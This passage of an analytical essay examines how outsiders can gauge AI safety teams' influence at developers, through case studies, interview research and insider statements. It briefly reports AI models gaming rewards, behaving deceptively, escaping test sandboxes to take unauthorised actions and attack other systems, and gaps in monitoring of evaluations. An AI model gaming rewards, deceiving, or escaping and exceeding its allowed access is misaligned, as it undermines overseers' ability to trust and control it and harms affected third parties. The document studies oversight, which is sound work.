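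Pay is one of the more promising indicators for banks, but outsiders mostly can't find out what AI developers pay their heads of safety. A listed American company has to publish the pay of only a few top executives, and at a company the size of Alphabet the head of AI safety is unlikely to be among them. Private companies needn't publish even that. If OpenAI listed its shares, outsiders would learn the safety head's pay only if it was high enough to require disclosure. Ellul and Yerramilli replace a missing figure with one just below the fifth-highest pay, but for nearly every developer the resulting ratio would not measure the safety head's own pay.

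Frequent reorganisations also make this method harder to apply to AI developers. Ellul and Yerramilli could use a bank's average index over 2005 and 2006 to predict its results in 2007 and 2008 because a bank's structure usually lasted long enough for the average to be informative. An annual snapshot of an AI developer could miss a role as short-lived as the one OpenAI gave its head of preparedness in 2026. It could also lead researchers to credit a new structure with a safe launch that staff had prepared under the old one.

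The hardest problem is deciding what to predict. For banks, researchers can use daily share prices and a standard definition of a bad loan. But these mostly measure losses to the bank and its shareholders, and much of the harm from an AI model may fall on people who have never dealt with the company. A developer's share price could rise while its model was helping criminals steal from another company's customers. Even for banks, the benefits of good structure were clearest in a crisis, and Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between their index and share returns in ordinary years. If AI safety teams matter most in rare disasters, outsiders would learn little from several quiet years about which teams were effective.

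The obvious alternative, counting published incidents, may make a company with a good safety team look worse because the team finds and publishes more of them. Suppose one developer has 10 serious incidents and its safety staff find and publish eight, while a rival has 20 but its weaker team finds and publishes only five. The rival would look safer by the public count. A researcher could reduce this bias by counting only incidents that people outside the companies discovered, but that would leave fewer cases to compare and still miss anything that happened entirely inside a company.

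## Reconstructing particular decisions

There are too few AI developers for statistical analysis, but outsiders can use process tracing to study a single decision closely if it is well documented.

Clues differ in how much they can prove. If a safety team's report delayed a launch, the report must have existed before the delay. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this kind of check a hoop test, which can disprove a claim but not prove it. An email from the chief executive saying "I've read the report, move the launch" would be a smoking gun, because it's hard to explain any other way. Outsiders can run many hoop tests on AI developers, but they rarely find a smoking gun.

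### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains who had doubts before the launch and why the company went ahead.

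The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and safety evaluations. Experienced model designers also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI did not say that the designers could block one.

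The automated results looked good and the trial users liked the model, but some of the designers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these impressions but decided to launch. A week later it said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust its metrics over the designers' impressions.

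The case is useful because OpenAI admits that it weighed the doubts and went against them, so outsiders don't have to guess whether managers heard them. It is much less clear what the designers wanted. OpenAI didn't report that anyone asked for a delay. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A designer who dislikes a model's new tone may still be happy to see it launched. The designers also may not have been on a safety team, so the case is evidence about expert staff more generally.

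A rival explanation is that the warning was too vague to act on. A manager with good test results, satisfied users and a few uneasy colleagues might launch even if they greatly respected those colleagues. This explains the launch fairly well, but not why the designers had no firmer evidence to offer. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but nobody had yet turned that work into a test that an update had to pass. The more important decision may therefore have come months earlier, when someone drew up the list of tests. OpenAI didn't say whether its researchers had asked for a sycophancy test and been refused.

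The withdrawal is poor evidence of the designers' influence, because by the time OpenAI acted it had information from far more people than the designers. It watched early usage and user feedback for two days, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

Their position improved afterwards. OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give spot checks more weight and to add tests for sycophancy. Under these rules a designer's concerns could stop an update, though somebody would still have to decide that they were serious enough.

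GPT-4o's original launch, in May 2024, had involved a more familiar conflict over how much time to allow for testing. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet its launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The testers clearly wanted more time, but OpenAI kept to the deadline. Whether longer testing would have changed the decision to launch is unknown.

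### E-mails about monitoring at OpenAI

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives with the more specific worry that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. In July, models under test broke out and attacked Hugging Face.

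The New York Times reported the exchange that September. Its reporters had seen the messages, according to DT Next's reprint of the article, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The warning and the reply are therefore better documented than most internal disputes, but the claim that no extra security measures followed comes from the workers.

The case shows how executives answered a safety warning from staff, but it can't count as a defeat for a safety team because the reporters didn't identify the two employees or their teams. The employees may have been safety researchers, security engineers or the people who ran the tests.

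The employees' formal rights are also uncertain. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company has internal channels for reporting safety issues, but such channels only let employees raise concerns. Other employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. The article doesn't identify the executives who answered the e-mails.

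Pusateri added that OpenAI took all security concerns seriously, had slowed some development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In the remarks the Times printed, he neither disputed the e-mails nor explained the executives' reply. The Times disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, so OpenAI would have had an understandable reason to deny the paper's account.

One rival explanation is that the executives thought they were already watching the most dangerous work. In August OpenAI wrote that it had focused its monitoring on models in use inside the company and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the highest risk. Anthropic made a similar mistake. It later wrote that its security work had overlooked evaluations, where it had generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI's executives may have shared an assumption common in the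 industry. But two people at OpenAI had pointed out the gap, and they reportedly got an answer about the schedule.

Another possibility is that OpenAI was slow to act on security warnings no matter who raised them. In July researchers at Hacktron, a security company, showed OpenAI how they could break into its systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September Patrick Wardle's team at the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire ChatGPT history. The report stalled in the official programme until Wardle contacted Stuckey and friends at the company.

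If insiders and outsiders met the same resistance, the e-mails are better evidence of OpenAI's general attitude to security than of its safety staff's standing. Wardle's experience also shows that a personal contact can achieve much more than an official channel.

A formal right to approve a test doesn't help if nobody asks for approval. In India in 2022, Microsoft tested a version of Bing that used an early form of GPT-4. It didn't wait for approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI had set up to review such releases. After Kokotajlo described the test to The New York Times in 2024, Microsoft first denied the story and then confirmed it.

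### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October as planned. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done. The model also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

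Jain's explanation is consistent with a safety team that wanted the launch stopped and got its way. But Jain gave it after the decision, and no public document shows what the team had recommended beforehand. Public documents also only partly show what formal right the team has to stop a launch. OpenAI introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" with the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, but that process covers use by the company's own staff. Under OpenAI's published framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides on a public launch.

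The cancellation also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode, which listed deception among the problems that could block a launch. If the company kept that promise, safety staff had a rule they could cite.

OpenAI had several reasons to launch. The model was better than earlier ones at handling complex tasks without human help, OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day, and Anthropic released a new model on the day of the announcement. Jain acknowledged that safety involves a trade-off.

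OpenAI also had good reasons to cancel the model that had nothing to do with the test results. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* lists several. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June and was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI had also disclosed several incidents involving its agents, and Sam Altman had called for the industry to slow down. Cancelling a model would have been one of the best ways for an executive to impress any of these audiences.

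Two other possible causes seem less likely. One is an investigation of OpenAI and other developers by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The agency confirmed the investigation two days after the announcement, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. OpenAI may have known about it earlier, but the public news came too late to affect the decision. The other is OpenAI's pause in training its newest models, which OpenAI said didn't affect GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian summary of The Wall Street Journal's article.

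Outside pressure alone doesn't explain why OpenAI treated the two Astra models differently. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, even though the Hugging Face attack was already public and the company had rated the model Critical for cyber risk. It kept that model on the market when it cancelled GPT-6.1. The difference OpenAI itself reported between the two models was the team's alignment result.

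The comparison is imperfect because pressure grew during September, and because withdrawing a model that customers already use is harder than cancelling one they have never seen. Jain's wording also suggests that the model only narrowly failed, which is when outside pressure is most likely to matter. OpenAI strengthened its alignment thresholds after the Hugging Face attack. If the release threshold was one of them, the attack may have caused the cancellation indirectly.

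Most likely, the team's finding determined which model OpenAI held back, and public and government pressure made the finding easier to accept. OpenAI probably would not have cancelled this model because of pressure alone if it had passed its tests. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the same near miss would have stopped a launch in a year with less pressure.

Three internal records would do much to settle the question: the written threshold with its date, the date on which executives first saw the results, and the launch plans from the weeks before. If the threshold was written before the results came in, and the plans kept the October date until executives saw those results, the case for the team's influence would be strong.

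How much the company gave up also matters. OpenAI lost some time and publicity but kept most of its investment, because it will use the same base model to build later GPT-6 models. A safety team needs less influence to win that concession than to have a model scrapped.

### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A third party had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests.

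Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly suspended internal ones. For several weeks it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of tasks that a model is rewarded for completing during training. The company described these steps a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Nolan (2026) noted that OpenAI was the only other leading developer to have revealed a training pause before then.

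Anthropic didn't say which team, if any, had asked for the pauses, and it cited no rule that required them. It said only that it needed time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (the isolated systems in which models run), according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The pauses delayed work on unreleased models while Anthropic was competing with OpenAI and preparing for an expected stock market listing, so safety staff may have had to fight for them. But the incidents alone could also explain the decision, because any sensible manager would have stopped a test that had just let a model act on other people's computers.

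The lack of a pause before July also doesn't show that managers had ignored their safety staff. Anthropic later wrote that its auditing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Its published safety reports had described the two tendencies it blamed, a habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. But the auditors hadn't realised how serious these tendencies were, so they couldn't have demanded a pause on those grounds.

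Anthropic's decisions from earlier in the year are better evidence. In February it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model learned to game its rewards. The model was addressing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned and adding excessive caveats to score well on honesty. The loss was small, and a model that cheats is also a worse product, so safety and product staff may well have agreed on the decision.

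In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. Staff were building environments faster than they could check them, and some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's private reasoning, which could teach it to hide what it was thinking. The teams responsible for monitoring and quality rebuilt the system, flagged more than a tenth of the environments, and put them back only after repairs. Each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run.

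This gave reviewers a say over what the company trains its models on, which outsiders rarely see. In some cases, though, reviewers dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Anthropic also tried to estimate what its checks had achieved by training a model on 80 environments that lent themselves to cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and none of the models without this training behaved as badly. This is decent evidence that the checks are worth having. The experiment doesn't show what model Anthropic would have trained without the checks, because Anthropic's normal training mix consisted mostly of environments that reviewers hadn't flagged. It also doesn't show how much persuasion it took to get the freeze approved.

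The clearest sign of internal influence is another effort from early April. By Anthropic's account, its security team "proactively directed" a company-wide campaign to strengthen defences, which took priority over research where necessary. Product teams stopped work on most new features. The transfer of about 150 product engineers that Anthropic made public in August was part of this campaign. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Axios reported the transfer alongside the response to the summer's incidents, but Anthropic wrote that most teams had met the criteria by early summer.

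Here a named team redirected a large part of the company before the incidents came to light, even though this considerably hurt its products. But the account warrants caution, because Anthropic gave it on 31 August, when it badly needed to show that it had been careful. It didn't say who approved the campaign, and executives had their own reasons to want it, since stolen model files would help competitors. A security team is also only partly a safety team, because it protects the company's secrets as well as the public.

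### A decision at Meta

Court cases can reveal decisions at companies that leak less. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal Meta messages that New Mexico's attorney general had obtained for a lawsuit about harm to children. In a March 2024 message, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls that could turn off Meta's AI chatbots, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused and said it was chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's decision.

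This record is better than the one on GPT-4o's designers because both what the staff wanted and what happened are clear. The group that built the product pushed against the staff's proposal. The link to Zuckerberg is weaker because the state's filing contained no messages written by him. He may have considered the proposal and rejected it, or product leaders may have used his name to end an argument. Meta said the state had selected documents to give a false picture.

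Meta announced parental controls in October 2025, 19 months after the staff's original request and after Reuters had published internal rules that allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. The delay and the public outcry make it more likely that pressure from outside the company led to the change. Anyone comparing only the staff's request with the later policy would credit the staff.

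### Delays before and after an incident

A delay is good evidence of a safety team's influence only if it would have been unlikely without that influence. After an incident, customers, lawyers, regulators and embarrassed executives may all want the company to pause, so it may well do so even if its safety team is powerless. There are usually fewer reasons to wait before an incident, so a delay then is usually better evidence.

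Suppose that after a serious incident a company with an influential safety team pauses 95 per cent of the time, and a company with a powerless team pauses 80 per cent of the time. Without an incident, the figures are 30 and 5 per cent. The strength of the evidence is the ratio between the two:

after an incident: 95 / 80 ≈ 1.2

before an incident: 30 / 5 = 6

If an observer initially thinks a safety team is as likely to be influential as not, a pause that follows an incident should raise the estimated chance of influence from 50 per cent to about 54 per cent, and a pause without an incident should raise it to about 86 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the gap will be large whenever an incident would make almost any developer pause.

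OpenAI's decision to slow work on GPT-6 Astra is mixed evidence of its safety testers' influence. In August 2026 the company announced that internal evaluations couldn't rule out critical cyber abilities, and it paused activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The finding came from tests before the model's release, which is some evidence that the testers influenced the decision. But it also came within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, when executives were unusually ready to listen.

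Two other OpenAI delays came before a launch. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Altman postponed an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, for extra safety tests. A company can't recall such a model once people have copied it, so safety staff had a strong argument for waiting. But this was the second delay that summer, and the model may simply not have been ready.

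In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely halted an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, saying that it wanted long-term research on how intimate chats affect people, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). Newser also called the project another shelved "side quest", so executives may have wanted the staff for something else. Even when there was no incident, outsiders still need to check whether a delay had ordinary commercial causes.

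Almost any company would have stopped some work after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's managers could choose what to restart first. They gave priority to safety and alignment work when moving projects to more secure systems, and they extended the initial two-week pause until 28 August for some larger training runs. Someone tracing these decisions would learn more by asking who set the order and conditions for restarting than by asking who wanted to stop.

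### Which decisions become public

All these cases reached the public because something went wrong, someone leaked or sued, or a company chose to talk. If a safety researcher informally persuades a product manager to drop a risky feature, neither has much reason to tell a journalist. The researcher may have a reason if the manager keeps the feature, especially if it later causes harm.

Suppose safety teams at two companies each have 20 disputes and win 15 of them. At the first company, angry employees tell reporters about four of the five defeats, and one victory becomes known. The second company has no leaks but announces three of its team's victories.

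| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes the team won | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Defeats the public hears about | 4 | 0 |
| Victories the public hears about | 1 | 3 |
| Apparent success rate | 20% | 100% |
| True success rate | 75% | 75% |

Readers would probably conclude that the second company listens to its safety staff and the first doesn't. OpenAI has had many leaks and heavy press coverage, so this effect may explain some of the difference between its reputation and those of quieter developers. The Times noted that Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped from test environments, but its article contained no comparable account of warnings from their employees. Those employees may have raised similar concerns, or they may not have foreseen the problem.

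Warnings that come true are also more likely to become news. Employees of a large company probably send hundreds of worried messages a year, and managers can't act on all of them. After the Hugging Face attack, reporters had reason to look for messages about monitoring, but not for warnings about dangers that never appeared. To judge whether OpenAI's executives were unusually dismissive, a researcher would need a sample of all the warnings they received, including mistaken ones and those that led to quiet fixes.

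The timing of disclosures can also mislead. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August 2026 Anthropic was insisting its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Two weeks later Anthropic revealed its own pauses, which had followed incidents reported around the start of the month. A researcher who compared the companies on 20 August would have recorded a pause at OpenAI and none at Anthropic. Similarly, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the Astra slowdown possibly the first "public example" of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. The word "public" matters because there could be earlier private examples.

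The bias can also change over time at a single company. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three warned that their former colleagues would become afraid to speak. If they are right, fewer disputes will reach the press, and OpenAI may appear to have less internal conflict even if its safety staff lose more often.

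Researchers can reduce the bias by choosing which decisions to study before they know how those decisions turned out. They could list every major model that a company launched in one year and look for evidence on each. They would find little about many of them, but the list would at least show what share of the launches involved a famous dispute. The cases below weren't chosen that way, so readers can't infer much about how often safety staff get what they want by counting wins and losses among them.

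| Decision | What staff wanted | Formal right | Opposing pressure | Outcome | Source | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Unclear; some designers felt that something was off | No blocking right described | Good test results and satisfied trial users | Launched, then withdrawn within days | OpenAI | The warning was too vague to act on |
| Monitoring of tests at OpenAI, 2026 | Better monitoring; the employees' teams are unknown | Internal reporting channels | Release schedule | No extra measures, according to the employees | DT Next, reprinting the Times | Executives thought other work was riskier, or neglected security generally |
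| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Probably no launch; no earlier recommendation is public | Blocking test before internal use; CEO or delegate decides on launch | Planned October launch, developer conference, competition | Cancelled; base model kept | Rai, quoting the head of safety systems | Political, legal and public pressure |
| Anthropic's security campaign, April 2026 | Security team wanted stronger defences | Not stated | Research and new product features | Product engineers moved and most new features paused | Anthropic | Executives wanted to protect company secrets |
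| Anthropic's summer pauses, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Work on unreleased models, competition | Some tests and training paused for weeks | Anthropic | The incidents would have made any manager stop |
| Parental controls at Meta, 2024 | A way for parents to turn the chatbots off | Not stated | Leaders of the generative AI group | Refused; controls announced in 2025 | Reuters, on court documents | The state selected the documents; product leaders may have overstated Zuckerberg's role |

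## Interview studies with safety and ethics staff

People who settle a dispute inside a company rarely tell journalists about it, but they might tell an academic who promises not to name them or their employer. Scholars have published anonymous interviews since 2019, mostly with people who worked on "AI ethics" or "responsible AI" at technology firms. Like today's safety teams, these employees tried to limit the harm their companies' models did, though they usually dealt with unfair or intrusive products rather than catastrophic risks.

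### Three studies of ethics staff, 2019 to 2023

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people they call "ethics owners", because in corporate language whoever is responsible for a task "owns" it. The interviewees worked, or had worked, at well-known companies with more than 1,000 employees and headquarters or large offices in California. Two were outspoken workers who managed nobody, and the others had more senior roles. The researchers also attended meetings of ethics owners.

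Nearly all the interviewees cited outside criticism of the industry as a main reason their jobs existed. But they had to respond to it in ways that suited companies with great faith in technical fixes, talented engineers and the market. A research leader explained that if an ethics process was a roadblock that added no value, people would skip it "because they don't have to". Common approaches therefore included checklists and software tools, which engineers were used to. Metcalf and colleagues feared that a company would consider its ethical problems solved once it had completed the checklist. Their article is mainly about the industry's culture, and they don't trace who caused particular decisions.

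Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Most were in the United States, and their jobs ranged from engineering and law to marketing. The researchers found them through contacts and referrals, and left out people who did only research. Eleven interviewees worked on responsible AI as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone.

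Several companies created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use. The volunteers had no formal authority over staffing, but they apparently influenced it. The researchers later held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups wanted employees, oversight committees and outside investors to be able to veto an AI system. The attendees were already interested in responsible AI, so the workshop shows what supporters thought the work lacked but doesn't show whether such vetoes would have worked.

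*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers at companies with about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees, and on about 40 hours spent at talks, conferences and webinars. The researchers therefore heard about launch decisions but didn't observe any.

Most of these workers found their colleagues friendly and willing to help. Recommendations that threatened a launch date still met resistance, and the result depended heavily on who was involved. Ali and colleagues describe this as decoupling between the companies' published principles and what product teams did. A few interviewees, however, said their companies required staff to assess a product's likely effects at the start of development and required a committee to approve any sensitive use.

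All three studies describe an earlier period. Ali and colleagues published theirs three months before Anthropic released its first Responsible Scaling Policy, so their interviewees couldn't argue that a model had crossed a published capability threshold. Today's safety staff sometimes can, which may make them harder to ignore.

### Newer research and the gap at frontier developers

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published up to August 2025. The reviewers, several of whom work at Microsoft, found that companies had made responsible AI work more formal since 2023, with dedicated jobs, routine tests and oversight boards. But more than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave this work lower priority than other AI development.

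This is less conclusive than 120 independent confirmations would be, because most of the studies relied on interviews, and if researchers keep recruiting similar people in similar ways, they will repeat the same bias. Emmanuelle Vaast used a stronger design, interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. They thought the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Since the interviewees were the same, a change in who agreed to talk can't explain the difference.

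Few studies deal with staff at the leading AI developers. Deng and colleagues say that researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and warn that older findings may not apply to them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes interviews with researchers at such companies, but the interviews are about the prospect of AI systems improving their successors. All of these researchers reported regular internal discussions of the subject, and one said that leaders raised concerns about it themselves. By contrast, many of Rakova's interviewees said that responsible AI could be a "taboo topic" at work. Open discussion is encouraging, but executives can discuss risks without delaying a launch.

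In 2024, Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the wider AI safety community. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Observing these settings can show how safety researchers persuade one another, but not how they persuade product executives.

The main obstacle to these studies is getting access to staff. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who agreed wouldn't let the researchers record them. Recruitment is hard even for less sensitive subjects. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), which is about how companies consult the people their AI affects, is based on only ten interviews.

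Anonymity is probably even harder to protect at a frontier developer. If a study quotes "the person who runs biological tests at a leading AI company", colleagues may easily work out who it is. Researchers who work in the industry can avoid some of these problems. Rakova's team included people from Accenture and Spotify, and Ali's included a researcher at Google. Such researchers may know whom to ask, but they also have employers and careers to consider.

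### How ethics staff gained and lost influence

Many of the interviewees had no right to block anything, so they needed a sponsor in senior management. A former ethics worker, whom Ali and colleagues call Morgan, said that sometimes no vice president would defend the team if it got in the way of a launch. Several of Rakova's interviewees held senior positions and thought this was why managers listened to their concerns. This kind of influence can disappear when one person leaves.

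An outsider can look for an executive who publicly defends costly safety decisions, then watch what happens to the team after that executive leaves. OpenAI, for example, closed its Superalignment team soon after co-founder Ilya Sutskever resigned. But OpenAI had reportedly refused the team's requests for chips, which suggests that even a co-founder's support has limits.

Interviewees also learned to argue in terms of product measures. Kate, who had held ethics roles at several companies, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and told them she was there to help them make a better product. Others argued that fixing a problem before launch was cheaper than fixing it afterwards. This works well when safer products are also more profitable. It was harder for James, an intern at a company that made its money from users' attention. His team had to prove that the company would lose more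 money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw strong enough evidence of this.

Successful persuasion of this kind is easy to miss, because the company's records may show only a quality improvement. Influence is more visible when product managers' bonuses or promotions depend partly on a safety result. Some job advertisements and company filings may mention such targets. A launch report would be even better evidence if it showed that the company accepted a slower or less popular product because of a safety finding. OpenAI's designers had no safety target of this kind to support them in April 2025, when good test results outweighed their unease about GPT-4o.

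Another common complaint was that product teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when a major change would mean missing the deadline. Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought earlier contact would remove most of the resulting anger, and he wondered why teams came so late. One possible answer came from Siva, a director at a large technology company, who said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team because product teams had their own standards and launch reviews.

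Outsiders need dates to judge how early safety staff join a project. They can check whether a model's safety report includes tests on unfinished versions, and whether the developer changed the model's training afterwards. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 75 per cent for its written protocol on whether to launch, but a company can follow such a protocol perfectly and still consult its safety staff too late to change much.

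People who objected also took personal risks. Sam, who had left a large company for a non-profit, said that loudly calling for "more brakes" was risky because the process had no place for it. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, partly because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel launches, with no protection if they resented it. Many interviewees thought that people from marginalised backgrounds faced more of this pressure. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) looked at people who went further and reported wrongdoing, and found damage to career prospects in 43 to 57 per cent of its cases, drawn from 15 industries.

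Staff who fear punishment have less influence because they choose their objections carefully or keep quiet. Outsiders can check whether a company promises in writing not to punish objectors and lets them take objections to someone above their manager. They can also follow the careers of people known to have objected. If several of those people are later promoted, their colleagues have some reason to believe the promise.

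Reorganisations did damage that wouldn't appear on an organisation chart. James had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects his team had already tried. Dave used to ask which member of a product team had the most influence, so that he could get that person to attend when he presented his results. Someone who works this way has to start again whenever the company reshuffles its teams, even if the ethics team keeps its name, budget and staff.

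After a reorganisation, outsiders can usefully check whether safety staff still work with the same product teams. The contributors named in successive safety reports give some indication, as does the number of managers a team has had. Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke and Saachi Jain have each led OpenAI's safety systems group at some point since 2024. The group may have lost some contacts through these changes, though a reorganisation can also create new ones.

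### What interviews can establish about influence

Interviews are very good for finding routes to influence that documents leave out. For example, Kate avoided the word "ethics", and one of Rakova's interviewees sent key colleagues screenshots of an algorithm's bad results to win support. A single credible account can show that a route exists, but finding out how often it works takes much better sampling.

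Staff who agree to be interviewed may not be representative of their colleagues. Suppose a company has 40 safety staff, of whom 10 feel ignored. If half of those 10 agree to an interview, but only a tenth of the other 30 do, the researcher will meet five people who feel ignored and three who don't. That is 63 per cent of interviewees, compared with 25 per cent of all safety staff. A study could also underestimate the share who feel ignored if the most frustrated people are too frightened to talk or have already left. Rakova's interviewees had been with their organisations for more than five years on average, so her study may have missed people who quickly gave up.

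Safety staff also seldom see how the final decision is made. A tester may submit a worrying report and later hear that managers have delayed the launch, without knowing that a major customer had asked for the same delay. That tester would probably overstate the report's effect. Another might understate theirs because a manager used the finding weeks later without mentioning its source. Both could be honest and still misjudge their influence, as the lobbyists did.

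Survey questions can also distort the results. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 80 per cent of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. This doesn't show that auditors have little influence, because an auditor who had 49 of 50 recommendations implemented would be among the 80 per cent. Asking what happened to each of an auditor's last five recommendations would be much more informative.

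The most useful correction would be to interview the people who received the advice. Ali and colleagues made a small start by contacting ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. This is far too few to generalise from, and an ethics team can affect a product through shared tools without the product's manager knowing. Still, interviews with ethics staff alone would not have produced this result.

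Product managers have their own biases. Siva denied that ethical problems had ever come up around his launches, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racially biased algorithms. Researchers should therefore ask several people separately about the same decision: the safety tester, the product manager, the engineer who would have had to make the change and the executive who approved the launch. Interviewing former members of the safety team would help correct for current members' fears. If the product manager mentions the tester's report before the interviewer does, that is good evidence that the report mattered.

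Product managers can also explain what they left out of a plan because they expected an objection. Safety staff can't, because they may never have heard of the idea. Metcalf and colleagues observe that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch.

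## Public statements, leaks and sworn testimony by insiders

Academics who interview safety staff usually withhold interviewees' names and employers, so readers can't check what they say. Other insiders speak publicly about particular companies, and outsiders can compare their accounts with documents, one another and the company's reply. But people who go public have often fallen out with their employer or want it to change, and safety staff who are content with their influence have much less reason to say so publicly.

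### The forms public statements take

The most common form of insider evidence is a statement made on leaving the company. People who leave know the company well and can no longer be fired, but their statements are short and mostly explain a career choice. People who give up a safety post but stay at the company may reveal even less. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela announced in April 2025 that he was now an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI, about three weeks after he had stopped running its Preparedness team. He explained that years of management had cut him off from hands-on work. His predecessor moved to other work in 2024 without a public announcement. Outsiders can't tell from either move whether anyone had listened to these two people while they ran the team.

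Open letters carry weight because many people sign them. In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", covered in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The Verge reported that they wanted companies to drop contracts that ban criticism, set up anonymous reporting, let staff raise concerns publicly and promise not to retaliate. A letter has to suit everyone who signs it, so it rarely describes a particular decision. This one shows that its signatories distrusted the internal channels, but it doesn't show how often safety staff lost arguments.

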